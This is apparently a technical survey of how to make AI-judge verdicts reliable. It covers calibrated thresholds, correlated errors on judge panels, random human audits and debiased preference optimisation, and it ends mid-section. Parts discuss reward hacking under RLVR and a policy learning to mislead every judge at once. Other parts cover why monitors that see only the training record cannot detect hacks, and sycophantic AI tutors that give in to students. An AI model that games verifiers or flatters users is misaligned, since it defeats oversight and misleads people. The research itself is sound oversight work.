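A developer who wants the verdicts it accepts from an AI judge to match human preferences at least 90% of the time might accept every verdict with a confidence of 90% or more and send the rest to people. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) tested this rule in *Trust or Escalate*, with GPT-4 judging summaries of Reddit posts. The accepted verdicts reached 90% agreement in only 42% of 1,000 random splits of the data. The rule works only if a judge's confidence matches how often people agree with it, and the usual measures of confidence were too high for every judge they tried.

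Their own method uses human labels to find a safer threshold:

1. People label a random set of 500 pairs, and the judge gives a verdict and a confidence for each.
2. The developer starts with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how many verdicts reach it and how many of those contradict the human label.
3. From these counts, a binomial test gives an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement.
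4. The developer lowers the threshold in small steps and stops before the upper limit exceeds the rate of disagreement they are willing to accept.

This gives the following guarantee:

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

Here λ is the threshold and α is the accepted rate of disagreement, 10% in the example. An unlucky set of 500 pairs can still lead to a bad threshold, but the chance of that is at most δ, which Jung and colleagues also set at 10%.

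The upper limit in step 3 is the largest disagreement rate at which the probability of a count no higher than the observed one is at least δ. If 200 verdicts reach the threshold and 14 contradict the human label, the limit is just under 10% and the threshold passes. With 15 contradictions, the limit is above 10% and the procedure stops. The judge's observed error rate can therefore be at most about 7%, three points below 10%, to allow for the small number of labels.

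The method also needs a measure of confidence that separates good verdicts from bad ones. Jung and colleagues show the judge a few past choices by one human annotator, record its probabilities for the new pair, and repeat this with up to five annotators. They use the average as the judge's confidence, which drops when these simulated annotators disagree. On AlpacaEval, this cut the typical gap between GPT-4's confidence and its agreement with people from about 22 percentage points to under 10.

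They then arranged three judges in order of strength, from the cheap Mistral-7B to GPT-4, and passed a pair to the next judge whenever a judge's confidence was below its threshold. The accepted verdicts reached 90% agreement in 90.8% of the splits, as the guarantee requires, but covered only 55.7% of the pairs. Having people label the rest would mean rating 44 of every 100 pairs, which is a lot of human labour. Coverage was higher, at 79.1%, on a set of chatbot conversations with an agreement target of 80%.

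The guarantee applies to the average error rate across all accepted verdicts. As many as one in ten can be wrong, and those errors could all be biased in the same direction. The guarantee also holds only if new pairs resemble the 500 labelled ones, so a developer would have to reset the threshold with new labels as the policy changes.

### Choosing among many responses

During reinforcement learning, a judge often has to compare a whole group of responses to one prompt. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the threshold method under these conditions by asking judges to pick the response people preferred from between five and 20 candidates. The method is meant to guarantee that accepted choices meet their target in at least 90% of the splits. With Qwen2.5-72B judging Reddit summaries, they met it in 82% of the splits when there were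 five candidates and in only 50% when there were 20.

Li and colleagues' explanation is that a judge's probabilities must add up to 100%. With 20 candidates, even a clearly better response may get a modest share, so a low probability no longer separates doubtful choices from safe ones. They compared pairs of thresholds to see whether the stricter one gave better agreement with people. It gave worse agreement in 14% of comparisons with five candidates and in 34% with 20. If confidence were meaningless, the figure would be around 50%.

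Something else in the experiments may also have contributed to the failures. The procedure can end on a bad threshold only if it passes the test at the highest bad threshold it reaches, and the test allows that at most 10% of the time. This is true even if confidence doesn't track risk at all. In theory, then, a poor measure of confidence should make the procedure stop early and accept fewer verdicts, without breaking the guarantee.

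The proposed repair has two stages. The judge first ranks the candidates, and human labels determine how long a shortlist must be to include people's favourite 90% of the time. The judge then picks one response from the shortlist, but only if its lead over the others is large enough for the pick to be right 90% of the time when the shortlist includes the favourite. Together the stages should give 81% agreement (0.9 × 0.9). They met that target in at least 91% of the splits for every number of candidates. With ten candidates, they accepted 64% of choices, compared with 50% for the best one-stage version.

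The repair needs more human labels, about 1,500 per task, and the combined guarantee also assumes that the shortlist is more likely to contain the favourite when the lead is larger. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* instead trains a separate model to estimate the judge's confidence.

### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger AI judge

When an AI judge has low confidence in a verdict, the case can go to another model instead of a person. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) first used JEV, a commercial service that returns a verdict and a probability for each possible label but no written reasoning. They passed doubtful cases to GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models available. JEV cost about 4 cents per 1,000 judgements, and GPT-6 Astra cost about $12.

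The team fixed a confidence threshold in advance and applied it to 1,610 new pairs. JEV's confidence fell below the threshold on 31% of them, and GPT-6 decided those. The combined verdicts were 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6's alone, at 41% of the cost. On two sets of harder problems, GPT-6 decided 74% of the pairs. There, the combination was as accurate as GPT-6 alone but saved only a quarter of the cost.

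This leaves fewer cases for people, but a stronger AI judge helps little with confident mistakes. JEV gave 2,332 of its verdicts a confidence of 100%, and 97.8% of them matched the benchmarks' labels. JEV and GPT-6 were either both right or both wrong on all but two of these items, so asking GPT-6 would have corrected at most two of the roughly 50 verdicts that contradicted the labels.

A confidence threshold can fail completely on some kinds of text. The team had JEV look for false statements in 200 general chatbot answers without a source to check them against. Its average confidence was 91%, but it matched the human labels only 53.5% of the time, little better than a coin toss. It was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, so a threshold would have sent people an essentially arbitrary selection of answers. GPT-5.4 was even more confident and matched the labels 56%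 of the time.

### How much a panel's agreement is worth

A panel offers another way to find doubtful cases. If nine judges erred independently, they would rarely all be wrong at once, so a unanimous verdict would almost certainly be correct. Kohli (2026) measured how far real judges fall short of this ideal in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

The panel had nine models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each of the 1,000 test items was a pair of sentences, and the judges decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already answered each item, and the most common human answer counted as correct.

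For every pair of judges, Kohli calculated φ, the correlation between their errors. It is 1 if the two judges are wrong on exactly the same items and 0 if their errors are unrelated. The average was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics then gives the effective number of judges, or how many independent judges would carry the same information as a panel of k:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

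With nine judges, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each judge's errors have variance σ², the average error of n independent judges has variance σ²/n. With k correlated judges, the variance rises to (σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ), because some of the errors no longer cancel. The effective number is the n that makes the two variances equal. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/φ, about 2.6 here, so a hundred more judges of the same kind would add less than half an independent vote.

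The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best judge alone was right on 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges had the same individual error rates but made errors independently, the majority vote was right on about 94%.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges had erred independently. They gave the same answer on 319 items, and 90.9% of those answers were correct, which leaves 29 unanimous mistakes. On the other 22 items, the judges must have split between the two wrong answers. A person who reviewed every split would have seen those 22 items but not the 29 unanimous mistakes.

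Half of the wrong answers on the 51 items were "contradiction", although only 16.5% of all items were contradictions. The judges evidently shared a bias towards that answer, and more votes from the same panel could not remove it. Kohli also tried other ways of combining the votes, including giving more weight to the more accurate judges, but these closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and what independent judges would achieve.

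#### Stronger judges share more of their mistakes

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) repeated this kind of measurement on pairs of chatbot responses. Their main panel was five small open models, each used with two prompts. They also tested larger models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
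| Kohli's nine models | 9 | 0.391 | 2.18 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.206 | 3.51 |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 0.42 | 1.64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Six large models and five small ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of the pairs, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Choosing models from different companies didn't help, because errors were about as correlated across companies as among Google's own models. Hossain and colleagues could not establish the cause of the correlation, but the difficulty of the pairs, as measured by the small models' results, explained little of it.

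The effective number describes how much the votes repeat each other and doesn't predict how accurate the majority will be. The mixed panel of 11 had the highest effective number in the table, but its majority was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The mixed panel might still be better for adjudication, because its small models would disagree with some of the large models' unanimous mistakes and so send those cases to people. They would also send people many cases that the large models had judged correctly.

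A low correlation doesn't mean that a panel is safe, either. In some of the team's experiments, a small group of judges shared a weakness that the others didn't have, and the average correlation fell while the majority's decisions became less reliable. The team recommends having people label a small trusted set, measuring the judges' accuracy and shared mistakes on it, and using the results to choose a voting method.

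### 530 disagreements and 100 agreements

To find out how many mistakes a panel makes when its judges agree, someone has to check cases on which they agreed. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) did this on a small scale in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*.

They tested whether AI tutors keep correcting a student who pushes back. In each dialogue, a scripted student states a misconception, the tutor responds, and the student presses the tutor to agree, for instance by citing their notes ("my notes literally say") or begging not to be told they are wrong. The tutor's second reply passes if it still corrects the mistake, and counts as sycophantic if it endorses the misconception or blurs the correction. The difference can be slight because a kind tutor uses much of the same language whether it corrects the student or gives in.

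GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each acted as a tutor, and both models judged whether each reply was sycophantic. They disagreed on 530 of the 4,529 usable replies. Kasneci and Kasneci settled all 530 themselves, classifying 520 as sycophantic and 10 as not.

The judges agreed on the remaining 3,999 replies. The researchers drew 100 of these at random, and 98 were usable. In 10 cases, both judges had passed a reply that the researchers considered sycophantic.

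| | Judges disagreed | Judges agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 530 | 3,999 |
| Checked by people | 530 | 98 |
| Sycophantic in the human verdict | 520 | 10 that both judges had passed |
| Estimated errors among unchecked replies | none unchecked | about 400 |

The last figure is a projection. Ten errors in 98 checks is 10.2%, and 10.2% of the 3,901 unchecked agreements is about 398. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from 5.6% to 17.8%, or roughly 220 to 690 replies, by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions.

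These hidden errors would change the study's main result. Kasneci and Kasneci report that 14.1% of the replies, or about 640, were sycophantic. Adding the estimated 400 missed replies raises the rate to about 23%, with a range of 19% to 29%. Having people settle every disagreement uncovered only about half of the sycophantic replies.

This is because GPT-5.2 flagged far fewer replies as sycophantic than Claude did. It flagged none of its own replies and 120 of Claude's, while Claude flagged 634 across both tutors. So in nearly every disagreement, Claude had flagged a reply and GPT-5.2 had passed it. GPT-5.2 was also lenient towards Claude's replies, which suggests that its standard was too low in general and that favouritism towards its own work mattered less.

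GPT-5.2 flagged so few replies that the panel in effect relied on Claude alone, and a sycophantic reply that Claude missed would usually pass both judges. The human ratings of the disagreements were also largely redundant, because counting a reply as sycophantic whenever either judge flagged it would have matched the researchers' answer in about 520 of the 530 cases. A random sample of 50 disagreements would probably have been enough to discover this, and the researchers could have used the other 480 ratings for something else.

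The estimate depends on how the researchers themselves read some borderline replies. They were also arguing that sycophancy in tutors deserves more attention, so independent raters might have overturned fewer than ten. But even the low end of the interval is 220 errors, more than 20 times the number of disagreements that turned out to be harmless.

### What a random check of agreements adds

Disagreement remains a good guide to where errors are. In the tutoring study, a human rating found a sycophantic reply 98% of the time when the judges had disagreed and 10% of the time when they had agreed. In Kohli's results, the majority was wrong on about 37% of the items that split the panel and 9% of the unanimous ones. People who reviewed every split would have had the chance to correct 251 of the panel's 280 mistakes, but they would have had to review 681 of the 1,000 items.

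A developer who only wants to correct as many labels as possible should therefore start with the disagreements. But the corrections don't show how many errors remain. After 530 decisions, Kasneci and Kasneci still did not know the error rate among the other 3,999 replies. They estimated it from 98 random checks. Given those results, the test that Jung and colleagues use would not have allowed a developer to promise 90% agreement on the unchecked replies, because the upper limit on the error rate was about 15%.

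Their method includes such a check. The 500 labelled pairs are a random sample, so they include pairs on which the judge was confident, and its confident mistakes count against the threshold. A rule that accepts every unanimous panel verdict lacks this protection unless the developer adds it.

Random human checks matter more when the judges' verdicts feed a training reward. If the policy learns to mislead all the judges at once, they may disagree less often, and a developer who watches only the disagreements might conclude that the model was improving. People can detect this by continuing to check a random sample of agreements and measuring how often the judges are wrong.

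The checks can also reveal mistakes the judges share. If all ten overturned replies had involved students who cited their notes, a developer could rewrite the judges' instructions to handle that case. That change could correct hundreds of verdicts that no person would read.

This sample is too small to rule out rare faults. Even if the researchers had found no errors in their 98 checks, up to 3% of the agreements, or about 120 replies, could still have been wrong.

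### When the human label is in doubt

All these error rates treat the human verdict as correct. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) examines cases where that was uncertain. Three inexpensive AI judges graded 1,000 proofs written for Olympiad problems, and were given a correct solution to each problem. Human experts had already graded each proof from 0 to 7, and a 6 or 7 counted as a pass.

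When Grayzel passed a proof only if all three judges did, the result differed from the human expert's grade on 121 proofs. The judges unanimously passed 45 proofs that the expert failed, about one in seven of their unanimous passes. The expert passed the other 76, which at least one judge had failed.

Grayzel then had GPT-5.5, a stronger model, regrade 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing the earlier grades. On whether a proof passed, it agreed with the judges 18 times and with the expert 22 times. The disputes often depended on a technical convention, such as whether a contestant may cite a well-known theorem without proving it. GPT-5.5 may make the same errors as the other judges, so its grades can't show that the experts were wrong, but they suggest that many of the 121 cases were not clear mistakes by the judges.

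The grading scale caused some of the conflict. The judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, while the experts could give every grade from 0 to 7. Of the 45 proofs that the judges passed and the expert failed, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5. A judge had to give a mostly right but incomplete proof either a 1 or a 6, and a 6 was a pass. To fix this, the developer would have to let the judges use the same scale as the experts rather than ask for another human opinion.

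In other studies, people have reviewed disputed labels and changed many of them. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined two datasets of news summaries that earlier annotators had checked for unsupported claims. Where GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with each other but not with the original label, two human adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases in one dataset and 55 of 63 in the other. However, the adjudicators had first read the models' explanations, which may have swayed them, and the study had no comparison group that worked without the explanations.

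*JEV-as-a-Judge* avoided this problem by having one team member recheck disputed items without seeing the original labels or the AI verdicts. On a set of factual questions, the recheck covered 26 answers that both JEV and GPT-6 appeared to have judged wrongly. In 24 of them, the evidence did not support the original label. Both judges had been right about those 24, which a developer who trusted the original labels would have counted as shared errors.

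An audit of agreements can go wrong in the same way, because a single careless rating looks exactly like a shared mistake by the judges. Such cases are few enough for a second person to rate them all, which would have meant ten more ratings in the tutoring study. The second rater should not see the judges' verdicts or the first rater's decision.

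## Random human samples that correct a biased AI judge: debiased preference optimization

The tutoring study used random checks to estimate the mistakes in thousands of replies that nobody had read. Prediction-powered inference generalises this idea by using a small random sample of human ratings to correct an average of AI ratings. Training a model on preference pairs minimises an average loss, so researchers have begun to apply the same correction to training.

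### Adding back the average gap

Suppose an AI judge checks 10,000 answers and passes 80% of them. People rate a random sample of 200 of these answers. The judge had passed 160 of the 200, but people pass only 140. The judge is therefore about 10 percentage points too generous, and the corrected pass rate is 70%. A different judge might have passed 50% of the 10,000 answers and 100 of the 200. People would still pass 140, so this judge would be 20 points too harsh and the corrected rate would again be 70%.

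Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, write the estimate as:

estimate = (1/N) Σ judge_i + (1/n) Σ (human_j − judge_j)

The first average covers the large set that the judge scored, and the second covers the n answers that people also rated. On average across random samples, the judge's mean score in the sample equals its mean in the large set, so the two judge terms cancel and leave the average human score. This holds even if the judge is poor, as long as the sample is random.

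Any one sample can still give an estimate that is too high or too low. The standard error measures the typical size of this error, and it depends on how often the judge and the human raters agree on individual answers. Suppose people pass 140 of 200 answers and two AI judges each pass 160. The lenient judge wrongly passes 20 and wrongly fails none, while the erratic judge wrongly passes 40 and wrongly fails 20. Both judges' pass rates are 10 percentage points too high, but the standard error of the corrected estimate is 2.1 points with the lenient judge and 3.8 with the erratic one. Averaging the 200 human ratings alone would give a standard error of 3.2 points, so correcting the erratic judge gives a less precise estimate than not using it.

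The formula for the variance, which is the standard error squared, shows why:

variance = Var(judge)/N + Var(human − judge)/n

AI scores are cheap, so N can be large and the first term close to zero. The second term depends on how much the gap varies from answer to answer. The gap's variance is 0.09 for the lenient judge and 0.29 for the erratic one, while the human ratings alone have a variance of 0.21.

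*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a tuned version, called PPI++, that adjusts how much the judge contributes. It starts from the human average in the sample and adds λ times the difference between the judge's overall average and its average in the sample. Setting λ to 1 gives the full correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value is roughly the covariance between human and judge scores divided by the variance of the judge's scores, which is 0.875 for the lenient judge and 0.25 for the erratic one. With the erratic judge, the standard error falls to 3.1 points, barely better than using no judge.

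### Correcting the training loss

DPO trains a policy directly on preference pairs and computes a loss for each pair. The loss is low when the policy favours the response labelled as better and high when it favours the other one. Training minimises the average loss over the pairs, so wrong labels make it minimise the wrong average.

In *debiased DPO*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, correct that average in three steps:

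1. Compute the average loss on the AI-labelled pairs.
2. On the pairs that people have labelled too, compute the loss once with the AI label and once with the human label, and average the difference.
3. Subtract this difference from the first average.

In symbols:

L(π) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(π; AI label) − (1/n) Σ w_i [ℓ(π; AI label) − ℓ(π; human label)]

Here π is the policy and ℓ is the loss on one pair. The weight w_i is 1 when the human-labelled and AI-labelled responses come from the same model. Otherwise, w_i is larger for pairs that the model behind the AI-labelled responses would have been more likely to generate.

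For any given policy, the corrected loss equals, on average, the loss that human labels on every pair would give, but the human sample still adds noise. Xia and colleagues prove a limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one. The part of that limit due to noise grows with √(d/n), where d is how often the judge and people disagree and n is the number of human labels. If the judge disagrees half as often, half as many human labels keep that part the same.

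Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, apply the correction to image generators and show that it amounts to changing the labels:

new label = AI label + (all pairs / human-labelled pairs) × (human label − AI label)

Suppose people label 20% of the pairs, and the label is 1 if the first image is better and 0 if it is worse. When the AI label is 0 and a person says 1, the new label is 5. Each mistake that people find counts five times because it also represents about four that nobody checked. When the person agrees with the AI judge, the label doesn't change.

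The formula implies a drawback to this amplification. In ordinary DPO, the pressure to favour a response fades once the policy clearly prefers it. On a pair where a person has overruled the AI judge, the corrected loss keeps falling without limit as the policy's preference for the person's choice grows. A policy trained for too long could therefore lower its loss by memorising the corrected pairs. Xia and colleagues made only three passes over the data in their test on film reviews, which makes this less likely.

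### The test with flipped labels

Xia and colleagues started with preference pairs whose labels they treated as correct. They flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate a poor AI judge, then restored the true label on a random 20% of the pairs. About a third of the labels were still wrong. They compared debiased DPO on this mixture with ordinary DPO, which treats every label as equally reliable, trained either on the same mixture or on the original labels.

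In one test, a small model with 125 million parameters learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone. GPT-4o mini supplied the labels that stood in for human ones. A separate sentiment classifier compared each policy's continuations with those of the starting model on 5,000 prompts. The other tests used chatbot replies and summaries of forum posts, and an AI judge compared the policy's responses with reference responses from the datasets.

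| Test | Naive mixing | Debiased DPO | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.92% | 93.30% | 96.14% |
| Summaries | 65.00% | 78.82% | 80.37% |
| Chatbot replies | 55.30% | 67.05% | 68.02% |
| Chatbot replies, weak AI judge instead of flips | 72.26% | 79.08% | 83.70% |

The figures are win rates. Debiasing closed about three-quarters of the gap between naive mixing and training on all true labels for film reviews, and about nine-tenths for summaries and chatbot replies with flipped labels. The last three rows come from policies that generated text with little randomness. With more randomness, the debiased policy slightly beat the one trained on all true labels in both flipped-label tests, probably by chance.

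Random flips are an easy test because they add noise rather than a consistent bias. If people prefer a response 90% of the time, flipping 40% of the labels reduces that to 58%, so a policy trained on the flipped labels would still learn to favour that response, though less strongly. A judge that always prefers confident-sounding answers can get a whole class of comparisons backwards. In theory the correction works for both kinds of error, but most of the experiments tested only random flips.

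The weak-judge test is closer to practice. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was the AI judge, and a larger one, Qwen3-30B, replaced the human raters. They agreed on 62% of the pairs, so the judge was wrong about as often as the flipped labels were. Debiasing closed 60% of the gap, compared with 92% for chatbot replies with flipped labels. This may mean that real errors are harder to correct than random ones, although the two tests also used different responses and evaluators.

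People supplied the original labels for the summaries and the flipped-label chatbot test. In the film-review and weak-judge tests, models supplied the labels instead. Qwen3-30B also picked the winners in the weak-judge test, so that result measures how well the method recovers one model's preferences.

In tests of a second debiased method, DIPO, the "human" rater was a model, Qwen3-1.7B. After finding that its labels were surprisingly good, the researchers ran a further test with the larger Qwen3-30B as the low-quality judge.

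### How many human ratings a judge can save

In the results of Dorner and colleagues, one number sets the saving when AI scores are plentiful and the developer uses the tuned correction:

ratings needed with the judge = (1 − r²) × ratings needed without it

Here r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In the earlier example, r² is 0.58 for the lenient judge and 0.05 for the erratic one, so they reduce the number of human ratings needed by 58% and 5%.

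Their main theorem is that r² can't exceed 0.5 when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges. Such a judge can therefore reduce the number of human ratings needed by at most half, however many verdicts it gives. The theorem covers pass-or-fail verdicts, and a slightly weaker version covers judges that give scores.

To see why the limit exists, suppose a model answers 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. The judge answers 80% of the same questions correctly and passes the model's answer when the two match. If their errors are independent, the judge fails 26 of every 100 answers, 18 of which are correct. Its verdict is right 80% of the time, but r² is only 0.17, so the judge saves about a sixth of the ratings. A high rate of agreement with people is therefore a poor guide to how many ratings a judge will save.

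Dorner and colleagues also measured how much an AI judge reduced the number of ratings needed on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. The number fell by more than half only when a leading model judged a much weaker one. A developer training its strongest model does not have a much stronger model to judge it.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, uses simulations to suggest a rule of thumb that a judge is worth using if r² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if r² is below 0.2. The accompanying software, evalstats, does not report corrected results from fewer than 15 human labels. Arawjo also shows a case in which a judge with "substantial agreement" with people produced a statistically convincing but false finding. The researchers in that example had used several judges and checked them against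 human ratings, but had not corrected the scores.

These rules are for measuring an average, such as a policy's pass rate, rather than for training a policy, but they suggest that the AI labels may have contributed very little to debiased DPO. If each response in a pair is equally likely to be the better one, flipping 40% of the labels gives an r² of 0.04, and agreement on 62% of pairs gives about 0.06. Both are far below Arawjo's minimum. A policy trained only on the 20% of pairs with true labels might have done about as well as the debiased one, but Xia and colleagues did not report that comparison.

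Giving the human labels extra weight in DIPO also raised the win rate on summaries from 71.7% to 77.6%. The experiments are good evidence that treating all labels alike wastes the human ones, but weaker evidence that adding a poor AI judge is better than leaving it out.

### Checking likely mistakes more often

So far every answer has had the same chance of a human check. Developers can often do better by checking more of the answers that the AI judge is likely to get wrong, as long as they allow for this in the calculation. Inverse-probability weighting does so by dividing each correction by the audit probability, the chance that a person would check that answer:

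estimate = (1/N) Σ [judge_i + (R_i / p_i)(human_i − judge_i)]

R_i is 1 if a person checked answer i and 0 otherwise, and p_i is the probability of that check. If an answer has a 10% chance of being checked, a gap found on it counts ten times. People find that gap only one time in ten, so it counts once on average.

Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 answers are hard, and the judge is wrong on 30% of them. It is wrong on 2% of the 8,000 easy ones. The developer can afford about 500 human ratings:

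| | Uniform audit | More checks on hard answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a check, hard answers | 5% | 12.5% |
| Chance of a check, easy answers | 5% | 3.125% |
| Weight of a gap on a hard answer | 20 | 8 |
| Weight of a gap on an easy answer | 20 | 32 |
| Standard error | 1.20 points | 0.96 points |

A uniform audit would need about 770 ratings to be as precise as the targeted one. The best probability of checking an answer is proportional to the square root of the expected squared gap between the judge's rating and the human's. For pass-or-fail verdicts, this is the square root of the judge's error rate. The judge is wrong 15 times as often on the hard answers, so they get only four times the chance of a check.

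An easy answer found to be wrong now counts 32 times. If its audit probability had been 0.1%, it would count 1,000 times and shift the estimate by ten points on its own. If the probability had been zero, as it is for unanimous verdicts in adjudication, nobody would find the mistake and no weighting could correct for it.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets a minimum audit probability for every item. Above that minimum, the probability is proportional to how much human labels are likely to vary given the AI judges' verdicts, which the method estimates from earlier audits. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous chatbots, the method needed about 870 human labels to estimate an average to within about five percentage points, while the best competing method needed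 about 1,100.

Targeting doesn't always help this much. In simulations in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026), uniform auditing had only about 8% more variance than the best possible rule. Pham and colleagues found little gain from giving pairs different weights, and they often sampled uniformly.

### When a simple sample is enough

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compared these methods with an older, simpler one. They sorted the answers by the AI judge's score, divided them into ten groups, and drew a random sample from each group in proportion to its size. The estimate is the average of the groups' mean human ratings, weighted by group size. The judge's scores affect only which answers people see, so the method needs no fitted correction.

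The researchers tested this on three datasets of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems whose answers people had checked against the cited evidence. In the main tests, people rated a quarter of the answers. On the preference data, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher without the score groups than with them. The best possible linear correction could be found only by looking at all the human ratings. Even that correction reduced the error by only 1% to 5% once the groups were in place, because the grouping had already used most of what the judge's scores could contribute.

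Liu and colleagues also tried shifting human ratings to the groups in which the judge's scores implied the most uncertainty. This reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems, but the change in error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

For the system that gained most, people rated all the answers in each of the five lowest-scoring groups the same way, so human ratings were more useful in other groups. For the system that lost most, the rule cut the top group's human ratings from 25 to five because the judge's scores there were close to 100%, but people accepted only 77% of those answers.

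Exaggerating the judge's confidence increased the error in 26 of 27 tests, while reducing it lowered the error in 20. When the judge is overconfident, the rule assigns too few human ratings to cases where the judge is confidently wrong. Proportional sampling within score groups is a sensible default until a developer has enough human ratings to show that a more elaborate method works better. It has worked well for measuring averages on fixed sets of answers, but the study did not test it for training.

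### Why a correction goes stale

A correction measured at the start of training can become wrong even if the AI judge doesn't change. Suppose the judge passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. When half of the policy's answers are good, the judge passes 60% overall, which is 10 points too high. After more training, 90% of the answers are good and the judge passes 84%, which is 6 points too low. Subtracting the old 10 points would give 74%, so the policy would seem to have improved by 24 points instead of 40.

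Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, avoid this by correcting for the judge's two error rates instead of its average gap:

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30)

When the judge passes 84% of answers, the formula correctly estimates that 90% are good. It stays accurate as the policy improves, as long as the judge still passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones.

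That condition often fails because the error rates depend on what the judge reads. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of AI agents that carry out tasks on websites, in which one judge recognised 84% of the successes in the shortest third of attempts but only 18% in the longest. They simulated four agents whose attempts differed in such ways. Error rates measured once and reused for every agent produced success rates that were off by up to 24.5 percentage points, and the resulting ranking of the agents was wrong in all 250 simulations. Checking a fresh random sample from each agent kept the bias below 0.3 points.

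A policy changes during training, much as the agent changes when a developer moves from one to the next. It may start to write longer answers, or kinds of answers the judge has never seen. If it turns to reward hacking, the judge's scores become increasingly inflated. Ameur and colleagues state that their guarantee for continuous monitoring holds only for an agent that is not updated.

Debiased DPO avoids part of the problem because its pairs are fixed. The corrected loss remains right on average for those pairs, but the policy's responses grow less like them as training continues. DIPO reweights the human-labelled pairs to account for this. If the current policy is 20 times as likely to produce a response as the model that first produced it, the human label on that response can count 20 times. Xia and colleagues cap these weights to keep training stable. Reweighting also can't help with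 a new kind of response, because it has no human labels.

The remedy is to keep collecting human ratings as the policy changes. A sample of 200 new ratings for each of the 300 updates in the Gemma run would total 60,000, so developers have reason to build smaller audits into reinforcement learning, as two experiments did in 2026.

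## Auditing outputs during reinforcement learning: two experiments of 2026

Two papers from September and October 2026 tested whether a limited number of audits could stop reward hacking while the policy was being trained. In both, a simple automatic check supplied the routine reward and a more reliable program did the auditing. Neither experiment used human raters, so the results need some adjustment before they apply to human auditors.

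### Why the training record is not enough

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a verifier accepts or rejects each output, for example by comparing an answer with a known solution or running a program against tests. An accepted output earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0. Some accepted outputs are wrong, for instance because the tests leave out inputs on which a program fails. The paper calls these outputs hacks, whether or not they look like deliberate cheating.

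The reward depends only on the total share of accepted outputs. Suppose that share rises from 70% to 90% while hacks rise from 20% to 60% of all outputs. The average reward goes up, but correct outputs fall from 50% to 30%.

Hacks can become more common during training because they contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted outputs. Moya and colleagues showed this in a small simulated problem where the verifier accepted two-thirds of the outputs at the start. When 10% of the accepted outputs were hacks, correctness rose throughout training. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 50%, it fell from the beginning.

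A developer can't rely on the training record to notice this. Suppose the verifier accepts two answers, A and B, and one of them is a hack. The verifier gives both a reward of 1 whichever one is the hack, so the policy receives the same updates and the record of prompts, outputs, rewards and gradients is identical. A monitor that uses only this record must reach the same conclusion whether A or B is the hack, so it will be wrong in one of the two cases. More rewards from the same verifier don't help, because they would also be the same in both cases.

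Moya and colleagues prove three results of this kind. No monitor is guaranteed to detect whether there are any hacks, since the record would look the same if every accepted output were correct. Even when hacks are known to exist, no monitor is guaranteed to label any particular accepted output correctly. And no correction computed from the record alone is guaranteed to make hacks rarer without also making correct outputs rarer, because a correction that makes answer B less likely suppresses a hack in one case and a correct answer in the other.

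This last result also applies to the Kullback–Leibler penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting model but contains no information about which outputs are correct. In an example from the paper that uses a related penalty, the policy has already learned to favour the correct answer over a hack that is also accepted. The penalty then pulls the policy back towards the starting model, which makes the hack more likely again.

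The proofs rule out a guarantee that a monitor will work, but one may still succeed on a particular task. A programmer who knows what the task requires may read an accepted program and see that it is wrong, using knowledge that the verifier's rewards don't contain. A second AI judge may also have information that the verifier lacks. But the same argument applies when an AI judge's fixed pass-or-fail verdicts are the reward, so those verdicts can't be used to detect the judge's mistakes.

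### A correction that uses audits

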